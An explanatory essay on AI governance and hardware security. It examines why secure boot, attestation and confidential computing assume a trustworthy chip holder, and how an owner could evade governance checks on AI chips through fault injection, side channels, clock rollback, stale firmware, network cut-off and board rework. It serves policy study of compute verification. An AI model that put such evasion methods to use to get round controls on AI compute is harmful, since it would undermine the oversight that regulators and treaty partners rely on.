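# Why chip security built to protect owners fails when the owner is the adversary

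## Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing in brief

Manufacturers build security features into chips to keep the software on them genuine and the data in them private. Three of these features matter most on the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Secure boot* lets each piece of firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware, run at start-up only if its digital signature is valid. *Attestation* produces a signed report of a chip's identity and the software it loaded. *Confidential computing* prevents the company operating a machine from reading a customer's code and data while the machine works on them. Manufacturers developed all three for people who own or rent computers. Policy researchers now propose that a government or treaty body use the same features to check, and sometimes restrict, what the holder of an AI chip does with it.

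Both uses involve the same parties. The chip maker, such as NVIDIA, Intel or AMD, designs the hardware, signs its firmware and issues its cryptographic keys. The owner is whoever holds the chip, with or without legal title, and controls its power, cooling, host software and premises. The tenant is a customer who runs work on a chip that someone else holds. The verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator, a chip maker or a treaty body, that relies on what the chip reports or enforces. A cloud company is an owner, and a hospital that rents the company's machines to analyse scans is a tenant. An AI developer with its own data centre is an owner with no tenant. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, also separates the organisation that built a model from the person who sends data to it, because each wants to keep secrets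 from the other and from the hardware provider.

### Hashes, signatures and device keys

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, often 256 or 384 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so comparing a firmware file's hash with the expected hash is enough to check that the file is the right one, even if it is many megabytes long.

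A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer holds two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the file against the signature, and the check fails if either has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that its contents are true.

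A device key is a private key that belongs to one chip. NVIDIA fuses one into each graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, during manufacture. NVIDIA states in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that the key never reaches software, firmware or the host system (the server around the GPU). The maker issues a certificate so that strangers can recognise the matching public key. A certificate is a small file that names the key's holder and is signed by a higher authority. That authority has its own certificate, and the chain continues up to a root certificate, which the chip maker signs for itself and everyone else has to take on trust.

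### From power-on to a working machine

Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied a typical AI server, with two AMD central processors (CPUs) and eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. When such a server powers on, the CPU first runs code from read-only memory on the chip. Nothing runs earlier that could check this code. It is part of the root of trust, the small part of a chip whose correct behaviour every other security claim depends on.

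The read-only code loads the firmware that prepares memory and other hardware. The firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system's core (the kernel). On a shared server, a hypervisor then divides the machine into virtual machines, each of which looks to its user like a separate computer. Secure boot checks a signature at each handover. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the motherboard stores a set of certificates and the firmware compares the bootloader's signature with them before running it. If the signature is missing, or matches only a revoked certificate, the machine halts. The kernel later checks hardware drivers in a similar way, though it may only disable a bad driver and let the rest of the system start.

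A data-centre GPU has several small control processors and its own start-up sequence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces that sequence on the H100. Some boards carry a separate security controller, an external root of trust, which checks the first firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor. Read-only code inside the GPU also checks this firmware. The NVIDIA driver on the CPU then places two further firmware images in ordinary memory and sends the GPU the address of the first, along with its hash, public key and signature. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first image and verifies its signature before the image runs. The first image then verifies the second, which manages the GPU from that point on. The host's software could alter either image in memory, but an altered image would fail the check that follows the copy. Hardware then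 blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

NVIDIA publishes little of this. Gu and colleagues pieced it together from patents, the open parts of the driver, a post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum and traffic they intercepted between the driver and the GPU. Some details remain unclear, such as which processor handles attestation. NVIDIA assigned this work to the Foundation Security Processor in a conference talk, but to another control processor, SEC2, in its patents. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security, since both processors are inside the protected part of the chip.

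Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but by itself it gives someone in another city no evidence of what happened. For that, chips also keep a record, in a process known as measured boot. Before each stage runs, the stage below computes its hash, which engineers call a measurement, and adds it to a special register. It does so by hashing the register's old value together with the new measurement:

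new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Software can add to the register this way but cannot set it to a value it chooses, and loading the same stages in a different order gives a different result. Anyone who knows the expected stages can repeat the calculation and compare the results. The H100's attestation report has room for 64 such records, covering firmware and configuration.

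### The confidential virtual machine and its GPU

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages, so a tenant has to trust the owner's software and staff. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose code and data the hardware shields from the rest of the machine's software, including the hypervisor and operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add to this definition that debugging tools do not work inside a TEE and that the TEE can produce a signed proof of the code it runs.

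Early versions, such as Intel's Software Guard Extensions, protected a single program and gave it little memory, and developers had to write software specially for them. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a study from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts these with the newer confidential virtual machine, which extends the protection to an entire virtual machine and so runs ordinary software unchanged. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key, and an engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor still allocates the memory but sees only ciphertext there.

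AI work complicates this because the tenant's data has to leave the CPU. A GPU needs the model and inputs in readable form in its own memory, and the standard PCIe link between the two chips runs through hardware that the tenant has no reason to trust. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, with an early release in July 2023 and a general release in February 2024. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU first carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret number over a line that others can overhear. From that secret they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 for the H100.

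The sender then encrypts the data and puts it in a "bounce buffer", a staging area in ordinary memory whose contents the host's software can read but not decrypt. The receiver copies the data into its protected memory and decrypts it there. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also attaches a tag computed from the key and the contents, so the receiver can detect and reject an altered message. Both sides count messages, so the receiver also rejects an old message sent again, because its number no longer matches. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can skip the bounce buffer when the CPU supports encryption directly on the link.

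Confidential mode also restricts the host's access to the GPU's control registers and memory, which an administrator on the host can otherwise read and change. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16-megabyte register space of an H100 in both modes. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it on. NVIDIA has not published what those fields contain, and Gu and colleagues ask it to do so.

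Large models need several GPUs at once. An eight-GPU Hopper server does not encrypt the traffic between its GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connection, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Blackwell does, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes prompts, outputs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as protected on the CPU, on both links and in GPU memory. NVIDIA's product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, extends the feature to the newer Rubin chips and to a whole rack of them. NVIDIA's own tests of a large language model on a Blackwell Ultra server showed a modest slowdown, with throughput falling by between 1.0% and 7.5%.

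### The attestation report

Once the virtual machine is running, a remote tenant without attestation must trust the owner's claim that these protections are on. Attestation provides evidence from the hardware itself. The H100 derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, signs a certificate for that key with its device key, and uses the attestation key to sign reports.

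Checking a report takes several steps, which Gu and colleagues followed in NVIDIA's own software:

1. The checking program collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU (for the attestation key and for the device's identity) and three from the driver (for the authority that provisioned the chip, for the model and for the root). It throws away the supplied root certificate and uses its own copy, because a corrupted driver could have supplied a false one.
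2. It verifies the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It fetches the report from the GPU and checks the signature on it. The request should include a fresh random number, which the report repeats, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected hashes for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the hashes in the report.

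A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the tenant can mark the GPU as ready, and the GPU accepts programs only after that.

In that arrangement the checking program runs inside the tenant's virtual machine. NVIDIA also operates a remote service that checks the GPU's report along with equivalent evidence from the Intel or AMD processor, since a sound GPU attached to a compromised CPU would protect very little. The tenant withholds anything secret, such as a model's decryption key, until the result arrives. The check normally happens once, at start-up, and the job then runs much as it would on any other server. When the tenant finishes and the GPU resets, the session keys and the contents of protected memory disappear.

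The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, defines the roles involved in attestation in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The "attester" is the device that produces evidence about itself. A "verifier" evaluates the evidence, and a "relying party", such as a bank deciding whether to connect to another machine, acts on the result. Writers on AI governance tend to use "verifier" for the last two roles combined.

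### What governance proposals ask of a chip

The distant party in these steps need not be a paying customer. Gloria Z points out that a company could let a treaty auditor request attestations from all its deployments, and the auditor would do almost exactly what a customer's software already does. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made a similar argument in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), noting that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the necessary parts. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS also warned that manufacturers do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

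*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes possible designs, following a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. In one, meters on the chip count its operations and the device key signs the totals, so a regulator could check a developer's claim about the size of a training run. Others deal with how many chips are joined in a cluster, where the chips are, and licences that expire after a set amount of computation.

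Together, the proposals call for three functions. A chip should report its location, so that an exporting government can tell whether someone has moved it to a forbidden country. It should report how much it computes and for what kind of work, or stay within a limit, such as a cap on the number of chips connected to it. It should stop working, or slow down, when its owner has no current permission to use it.

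## Whom chip security protects, and from whom

Each of these functions works against an owner who wants to break the rules, by reporting what the owner would rather hide or stopping work the owner wants to continue. In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) pointed out that the word "security" has no meaning until someone asks "Secure from whom?" Engineers answer with a threat model, which states whom a design protects, from whom, what the attacker can do and what they assume is safe.

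Here, as in CNAS's usage, an adversary is anyone who tries to get round a mechanism on a chip, including a company that wants to escape a regulation. The table below shows who fills each role in secure boot, confidential computing and governance.

| Use | Protected party | Adversary | Party trusted with physical custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The owner, who wants genuine firmware | Anyone who tries to load altered firmware, usually through software | The owner |
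| Confidential computing | The tenant, and anyone whose data or model the tenant runs | The owner's software and the staff who administer it | The owner |
| Governance | The verifier, and the public or treaty partners it acts for | The owner, alone or together with a tenant | Nobody: the owner has custody, but the verifier cannot assume good conduct |

An owner who wants genuine firmware has no reason to attack secure boot. Confidential computing protects a tenant from the owner's software but relies on the owner to guard the building. Governance has to protect the verifier from the owner entirely, even though the owner still controls the chip, the building and the power switch. The design can no longer assume that the owner will behave well, because the verifier wants to check whether the owner does.

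Some existing products only partly fit the secure boot row. The iPhone's check on applications enforces Apple's rules on the phone's owner, and games consoles do much the same.

### What confidential computing already distrusts

Confidential computing already distrusts the owner's software, so it is too simple to say that chip security trusts the owner and governance can't. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, distinguishes between housing the running machine and operating the hypervisor, though a single cloud company usually does both. The design trusts the company only in the first role. It aims to stop an employee with full control of the hypervisor or a technician who handles machines that are switched off, but not a technician who attacks a running machine with specialised equipment.

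The design also lets the owner stop the work. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, treats the cloud provider as untrusted but does not consider interruptions, because TEEs are designed so that the provider can halt them at any time.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides trust among seven parties. They include a model developer who supplies an encrypted model and an enterprise that supplies the data. A separate key-release authority withholds the model's decryption key until attestation succeeds.

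| Party | What the design relies on it for | What the design keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved software and protecting its own model | The enterprise's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Deciding which data may enter the service and what the service may log | Readable model weights, model keys and model internals |
| Platform operator | Availability, correct launch and approved operation of the platform | Readable weights, model keys and the contents of memory during a run |
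| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | A correct implementation, verifiable measurements, patches and enforcement of key release | Live model keys, unless it runs a trusted key-release service |
| Application developer | The application's behaviour, access rules and logging | Model keys and readable weights |
| Key-release authority | Enforcing the release policy and keeping it open to audit | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
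| End user | Sending authorised inputs to approved applications | Model internals and administrative control |

The platform operator is the owner or acts for the owner. NVIDIA says the operator can still switch the machine off, block the network or refuse to launch the virtual machine. NVIDIA also does not claim to protect against physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through traces such as power use or timing.

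The right-hand column shows why the scheme carries over badly to governance. It lists things that a party might read or get into, such as weights, keys, logs or an administrator's account, and none of these entries limits what the operator computes. An operator could respect all of them and still train a forbidden model on spare GPUs. The table has no row for a regulator, and adding one would introduce a new kind of distrust, about what the operator does with the chips rather than what it sees.

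Physical custody already causes trouble in commercial use. NVIDIA offers designs to developers of leading models who want to install those models on sites their customers control, so that customers need not send their data out. The customer then has both a copy of a valuable model and the machine it runs on. In describing one of these designs, NVIDIA promises developers "absolute IP protection from the host". NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attack, so the promise is consistent with it only if "the host" means the host's software.

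Two research proposals try to close this gap for tenants. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that tenants have to trust the machine's location, because Intel and AMD leave sophisticated physical attacks out of their threat models. It recommends that attestation also show that the machine is in a trusted cloud data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes doing this with a second signed report from a separate security chip that the cloud provider has certified. Both proposals openly require tenants to trust the provider. *Proof of Cloud* justifies this on the grounds that a physical attack on the provider's own data centre would put its reputation at risk.

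### When the tenant and the owner are one party

Confidential computing depends on a conflict of interest between tenant and owner. The tenant chooses the software and holds the keys, the owner holds the machine, and the hardware protects the tenant's work from the owner. An AI developer with its own data centre is both tenant and owner. Encryption then shields the developer's work from the developer's own hypervisor. This helps the developer against a rogue employee, but it gives a regulator no information about the work and also hides it from the regulator.

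Gloria Z compares the adversaries in commercial confidential computing and under a treaty. In the commercial setting, the adversary is a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners. Under a treaty, it may be a state that wants to train models in secret and has had access to the data centre in advance. In that case, the parties that the hardware is supposed to separate may be one entity, or they may collude, as a developer and a separate cloud company could.

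Attestation can restore some of the verifier's visibility. If the verifier approves in advance a program that logs its own use, a signed report can identify that program while encryption hides the data. Gloria Z favours this arrangement because it protects users' privacy. But the verifier then depends entirely on the report, which comes from a chip the owner holds. An ordinary cloud tenant depends on the report too, but the cloud company has little to gain from taking a machine apart to read one customer's data. An owner bound by a treaty needs only one convincing false report to get what it wants.

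### The argument by premises

The case against relying on commercial chip security for governance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A security guarantee holds only while the assumptions behind it hold.
2. Some of the assumptions behind today's chip security concern the conduct of whoever has physical custody.
3. Governance needs guarantees against whoever has physical custody.
4. Therefore a verifier cannot rely on the guarantees that need the holder's good conduct.

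When an assumption behind a security guarantee is false, there is no longer a reason to believe the guarantee, though an attack may still never come. Many assumptions are also a matter of degree. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) describes one as trust that an attacker with physical access cannot extract the chip's root secret "cheaply" or "easily". If that trust weakens, extraction becomes possible at some price, but the chip still deters any owner who would gain less than that by cheating. Bellemare wants researchers to work out what attacks cost, so that people who build on today's hardware can allow for it.

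Bellemare's list of six assumptions behind current TEEs helps settle whether they concern the chip's holder. He wrote for blockchain projects, which often run software on strangers' machines and so faced a version of the owner-as-adversary problem before AI governance did. Three of the assumptions concern the chip maker: that it designed the chip as it claims, manufactured it to that design, and let nobody learn the root secret in the factory. The other three depend at least partly on what someone near the chip can do. They are that nobody can easily extract the root secret afterwards, that computations do not leak data through side channels, and that nobody can forge an attestation.

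The AMD primer assumes that the physical host refrains from invasive attacks, so a dishonest owner makes the assumption false simply by deciding to cheat. Bellemare's assumption is about capability rather than conduct. It holds that the attacker cannot extract the secret cheaply, which stays true until somebody finds an affordable method.

A designer might therefore try to replace trust in the host's good conduct with trust in the hardware, roughly as *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) does. The paper treats the companies that supply the machines as malicious and grants them full physical control, along with control of the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware settings. It then assumes that they cannot break hardware-backed cryptography, compromise secure key storage or forge attestation signatures. But the design runs on Intel's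 TDX, and Intel does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attack, so the paper assumes more of the chip than its maker claims. Researchers have also demonstrated practical physical attacks on current TEEs. The AMD primer takes those results as confirmation that designers were right to leave such attacks outside the threat model. A governance scheme has to defend against them, so for that purpose the same results count against relying on current TEEs.

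Chip security used for governance has to work against dishonest owners, even though most owners will probably comply. Some would welcome a way to prove it, and O'Gara and colleagues note that location checks would let chip owners show cheaply that they still have their chips and have kept to export rules. But an honest owner's proof has value only if a dishonest owner could not have produced the same proof, because the verifier doesn't know in advance which kind of owner it is dealing with.

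A guarantee can still hold when one argument for it fails, because another argument may support it. For example, a regulator who doubts a chip's operation count might get the same figure from electricity records that the owner cannot alter. Relying on the guarantee becomes unjustified when every argument for it assumes that the chip's holder will behave.

### The survival rule

Reversing this argument gives a test for the guarantees that governance needs. A guarantee still holds against the owner if at least one complete argument for it uses no assumption that the owner can falsify. An owner can falsify an assumption if it can make the assumption untrue through actions it is willing to take.

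With a sound signature scheme, a valid signature shows that someone with the key signed a report, even when the chip's owner is the adversary. To conclude that the chip itself signed it, a verifier must also assume that the key never left the chip, and whether an owner can extract the key depends on the hardware. Proposals to check a chip's location rely on the fact that signals cannot travel faster than light, which no owner can change, but they need other assumptions too.

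Site security fails when the owner is the adversary. Gloria Z mentions cameras and locked cages as the normal deterrent to a rogue employee who might tamper with a machine. They protect a tenant from the employee because the owner wants them to work, but when the owner is the suspect, the owner still controls them.

Whether availability matters depends on the rule the verifier wants to enforce. An owner can always unplug a chip, but this doesn't undermine a ban on large training runs, since an unplugged chip trains nothing. If the rule requires chips to send reports, a chip that sends none may be broken, in storage or doing forbidden work, so the verifier has to decide in advance how to treat missing reports.

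How the rule applies depends on the owner, because a start-up and a state can falsify different assumptions. An owner normally cannot falsify assumptions about the chip maker, but Gloria Z warns that a state might have leverage over a hardware vendor, and thinks it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors based in one country. Much of the research on governance also depends on sound hardware. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that mechanisms such as checks on a chip's workload assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and lists affordable protection against tampering, at the scale of modern AI chips, as an unsolved problem.

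### How hostile the owner is

CNAS distinguishes three contexts for these mechanisms: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. The defences a chip needs depend on the context. A minimally adversarial owner has little to gain from tampering, or too much to lose, so software checks like those chips already carry may be enough to prevent carelessness and casual evasion. A covertly adversarial owner will cheat if it expects not to be caught. An openly adversarial owner doesn't care who finds out, perhaps because it is beyond the verifier's reach or has already left the agreement.

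Covert and open cheating require different hardware defenses. A chip that shows permanent marks after tampering makes covert cheating harder if inspectors visit occasionally, and CNAS thinks this could be enough where such visits are possible. The marks do not stop an owner who refuses all inspections. Stopping that owner requires a chip that resists the attack itself, which CNAS presents as a later goal that would make inspections less necessary.

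CNAS therefore recommends introducing the mechanisms in stages, with the US government granting export licences for each region according to the chip's security features. Under this plan, even a weak mechanism, such as a licence check delivered as a firmware update, could serve as an extra precaution for exports that the government had already decided to allow, including those to places with a high risk of smuggling. The danger is that officials later treat the same check as sufficient reason to allow an export they would otherwise have refused.

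An adversary's willingness to risk detection is separate from its resources. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts adversaries by resources. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in software and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government could mount selective physical attacks with equipment that anyone can buy. States have specialised laboratories that can examine and alter individual chips, but Ansari thinks compromising the supply chain is their more serious option, since a weakness could then reach a whole production run.

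Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and other groups outside government, and leaves detectable evidence when a state attacks its own chips. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The argument works for a state that remains in a treaty and values its standing there, but not for one that has decided to leave, whatever evidence its chips preserve. A verifier therefore has to consider both what an owner can do and what it minds others knowing. On what owners can do, Ansari quotes a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that the security features on existing GPUs "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

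### Smart cards and divided ownership

Security engineers faced the same division of roles in the 1990s with a much cheaper device, the smart card, which is a plastic card with one small processor and no screen or keyboard. In *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, Schneier and Shostack (1999) started with an ordinary computer, in which one party controls everything, and separated its functions step by step until they had a smart card, noting the attacks that each new division allowed.

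They counted at least five or six parties in a typical system: the cardholder, the terminal that reads the card, the owner of the data on the card, the card's issuer, its manufacturer and the writer of its software. With a stored-value card, which replaces cash, a customer carries the card, a merchant owns the terminal, and a financial institution issues the card and owns its data. A customer who can change the recorded balance can create money. The card has to prevent this even though the attacker "has access to the card on his own terms" and can take it to a laboratory or destroy several cards to learn how they work.

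An AI chip under governance fits this scheme closely. The verifier resembles the data owner, because it relies on a record, such as a count of operations, inside a device that someone else holds. The chip's owner is both cardholder and terminal, because it controls the chip and every connection to it. Schneier and Shostack gave pay television as an example of this combination. Subscribers kept both the card and the set-top box at home, where they could work on them for as long as they liked. Attacks on the data inside cards had been especially effective against pay-television systems.

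Schneier and Shostack expected changing the system around a smart card to help more than hardening the card. Their main remedy was to combine roles, because a cardholder who also owns the data has no reason to attack it. Regulators cannot combine the roles of chip owner and verifier without becoming cloud companies. They can change who has custody, for instance by requiring that certain chips stay in buildings run by a party the verifier trusts. That would restore the assumption behind commercial chip security, which is that whoever holds the chip can be trusted.

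They also saw less risk in cards that held nothing worth altering. A phone card can store the caller's balance, or only an account number while the phone company keeps the balance in its own database. An operation counter on an AI chip is like the balance stored on the card, and a count that the verifier keeps is like the balance in the company's database. However, a phone company supplies the call and can refuse it when the account is empty, while an AI chip does its arithmetic on the owner's premises and needs nothing from the verifier unless the manufacturer builds in such a need.

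### Stolen chips, honest landlords and seized data centres

Roles can also change after a system is in use. Schneier and Shostack call an attack transformative when a new party takes over a role and brings different motives to it. Their standard case is a stolen card. The thief doesn't care what happens to the cardholder later, so a bank that relies on billing or prosecuting customers who cheat can't deter the thief that way. But the thief lacks the secret code that activates the card, and has only until the cardholder notices the loss to use the card.

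Neither limit helps much with a stolen AI chip. A data-centre GPU doesn't normally need a secret code from its user. The legal owner may notice the theft within hours, but that helps only if someone can then disable the chip, and a GPU that runs without authorisation will keep working. The thief now controls the chip's power and surroundings, and so is its owner for security purposes, while the company with legal title wants the same thing as the verifier. A mechanism that was adequate against the company, because the company feared inspection, now has to withstand an openly adversarial owner whom no inspector can find.

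The problem is much easier when a cloud company obeys the rules but a customer tries to train a forbidden model on its machines. The customer has access only through software, so the assumption about custody is true and the hardware works under the conditions its designers expected. The company can't read the customer's encrypted work, but it knows how many chips the customer uses, for how long, how they are connected and how much power they draw. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

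A verifier cannot easily tell whether a cloud provider is honest, because a colluding provider's chips could send the same reports as an honest provider's. *Proof of Cloud* trusts providers because of their reputation, but reputation protects a verifier less than it protects a customer. A provider that spied on its customers would lose them, whereas one that helped a large customer evade a regulator would keep that customer and might win others. The verifier needs some other way to keep the provider honest, such as audits, legal penalties or an operating licence that the provider could lose.

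When a state commandeers a data centre, control can pass from an honest operator to a hostile one overnight. Reports from before the seizure keep their value if the verifier has stored copies, because they describe the chips while the company still held them. For later reports, the verifier can no longer rely on the company's good conduct, and the reports may not show the change because the chips, keys, certificates and firmware can all be the same as before. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that sensitive keys are gone once a machine is no longer in its protected location, but a state that takes over the building leaves the machines where they are.

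A developer whose encrypted model was in use at the time can refuse to release the key for any new session. The developer cannot recall a model that is already running, because the usual attestation check happens only at the start of a session. The state has laboratories, thousands of identical chips to practise on and no deadline. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to alter or probe thousands of chips one by one. That limits the state only if the chips must be altered before they can do forbidden work, and if secrets taken from one chip do not help in attacking the next.

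## What the owner controls: power, cooling, host software, time and access

An owner controls a chip from the day of delivery, and a state that seizes a data centre gains the same control. Whoever holds a chip supplies its electricity and cooling, runs the host software, and decides whether it connects to a network and who has physical access to it. For each of these, chip designers usually assume that the holder wants the chip to work properly.

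### Voltage and clock signals

A digital circuit gives correct results only while its supply voltage stays within a certain range and its clock signal, the regular pulse that times each step, runs no faster than the circuit can follow. The maker specifies both limits and assumes that the holder will respect them, since ordinary customers have no use for a chip that makes mistakes. But the owner's equipment supplies the power, so an owner can disturb it deliberately to cause a particular mistake. Engineers call this fault injection. If the circuit errs while checking a signature or a licence, a check that should fail can pass, even if it was designed correctly.

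*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design meant to withstand an owner who tries to disturb the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would be spread across an AI chip, and each would let one essential piece of logic run only while the block held valid permission. A disturbance aimed at one circuit usually fails, and the owner would have to succeed against thousands of physically separate circuits. Petrie also suggests running the blocks' checks at random moments and adding a detector that wipes a block's permission when it senses interference.

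The power a chip draws varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, and the owner can measure this as closely as it likes. An analyst can sometimes work out a secret key from these measurements. O'Gara and colleagues report that these methods keep improving and newer ones use machine learning to defeat established defences.

Switching the power off disables any safeguard that needs electricity, so a tamper sensor may do nothing while the chip sits in a crate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest research into backup batteries, or even a continuous power supply during shipment, much as hauliers keep some goods refrigerated. A meter that saves its total to permanent memory once an hour could also lose most of an hour's count if the power fails just before the next save. A capacitor with enough charge to save the total as the power fails would prevent this.

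In Petrie's main design, each block's permission resets to zero when power returns, so after an interruption the owner loses any unused permission and no record of use is erased. One variant instead records each used licence by permanently altering a tiny element on the chip. This requires a high-voltage supply from outside the block, which Petrie concedes an attacker might be able to disable.

### Temperature and cooling

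Data-centre operators normally keep chips within their rated temperatures, because overheated chips fail. Security circuits also depend on this. Some chips, for example, derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences between supposedly identical circuits (a physical unclonable function), so that they don't have to store the key in permanent memory. Bellemare explains that heat and voltage add noise to the result, which the chip must correct before using it as a key. An owner who ran the chip far outside its normal temperature range might cause more errors than the chip could correct. Without the key, the chip could not sign anything, but this would not harm the verifier as long as the verifier treats a missing signature as a failure.

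Tamper sensors are harder to get right because they must tolerate the normal variation of a machine that draws hundreds of watts. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt training in a large cluster. If each chip raised one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day. Loosening the threshold to avoid this gives the owner more room to tamper undetected.

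However, the owner cannot eliminate the heat the chips produce. Ansari reports that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres and that large facilities already meter their electricity. Neither measurement alone can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

### Host software and updates

Confidential computing already treats the driver's surroundings and the hypervisor as hostile, and signature checks stop an owner from loading its own firmware. But the owner still chooses which signed version to install and when. Makers assume customers want security fixes, because a flaw normally endangers the customer. An owner who benefits from a flaw has reason to keep the old version, which still carries a valid signature. A fix therefore reaches only the chips whose owners want it, unless something forces the others to update.

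CNAS proposes a security module on the chip that blocks operation unless the firmware is current. The module has to receive information about which version is current over a connection that the owner controls. Forced updates also bring new flaws. The hardware designer who writes the blog bunnie studios, and was advising a start-up on a new security chip, describes "a constant stream of newly minted bugs with each update".

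Host software can also access counts that a regulator might want. GPUs already count arithmetic operations, memory traffic and data sent to other chips, to help programmers find faults and tune performance. Owners have little reason to falsify these counts unless a licence or law depends on them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the counters. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to meter computation, since they are already in the chip, but also the weakest against an adversary, because firmware interfaces expose them.

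### The network and the date

A device learns over its connection that its maker has revoked a certificate or that a permission has ended, and the owner can cut that connection or delay its messages. Petrie concludes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown location. Petrie's design therefore requires each block on the chip to receive regular permission to keep working.

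A verifier can't treat a lost connection as proof of cheating, because honest owners disconnect machines too. Many leading AI developers want to isolate their systems from the internet to protect them from theft, according to O'Gara and colleagues. In Petrie's design, a request for new permission would send about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, and Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated sites may worry about what else could leave that way. Petrie suggests permissions that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact or carry the messages on a storage device.

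Computers usually take the date from a clock on the motherboard or from the network, and the owner can set either. If the chip has no other source for the date, a permission that expires on 1 June stays valid for as long as the owner keeps the date set to May. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that some schemes may need a secure clock near the chip, for instance to recognise an old message sent again. Petrie's blocks don't need the date because each authorised operation uses up part of their allowance. Turning the clock back therefore gains the owner nothing. However, a chip that stays powered but idle keeps its allowance, so an owner could collect permission while relations were good and use it after they had broken down.

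### Boards, packages and buildings

A chip on an ordinary server board receives its signals from parts that the manufacturer fitted, but the owner can replace those parts or move the chip to another board. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, so a trade in reworking boards already exists. One defence is to pair components so that they check each other's identifiers and do not work in a new combination. The package around the chip also needs protection, because an AI accelerator combines separate pieces of silicon for computing and memory, and an owner may find a weakness in the connections between them without opening any of the pieces.

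Work on the silicon itself is harder. Petrie notes that circuits made with processes below 7 nanometres have features too small for the most common focused-ion-beam tools, which add or remove material on a finished chip. But O'Gara and colleagues report that these tools and the electron microscopes used to study chips are getting cheaper, and chip makers need the same techniques to diagnose faulty products.

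*BARE-AI* (2026) proposes building monitors into AI hardware to protect it against attacks that flip bits. Like current TEEs, it leaves invasive physical attacks out of its threat model, because they defeat all hardware without tamper resistance equally. A monitor meant to watch the owner could not exclude these attacks, because the owner has physical access to the hardware.

The owner also decides who enters the building, so it can bring in specialists, give them a workshop and delay inspectors at the gate. Physical work on the machines need not look suspicious, because honest operators also open servers to replace failed parts. O'Gara and colleagues note that a sealed enclosure, one of the main proposals against tampering, would interfere with those repairs. Bellemare cites a project called SpaceTEE that avoids the problem of custody by placing security hardware on small satellites, but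 anyone is unlikely to do that with a rack of GPUs.

### Years of work and spare chips

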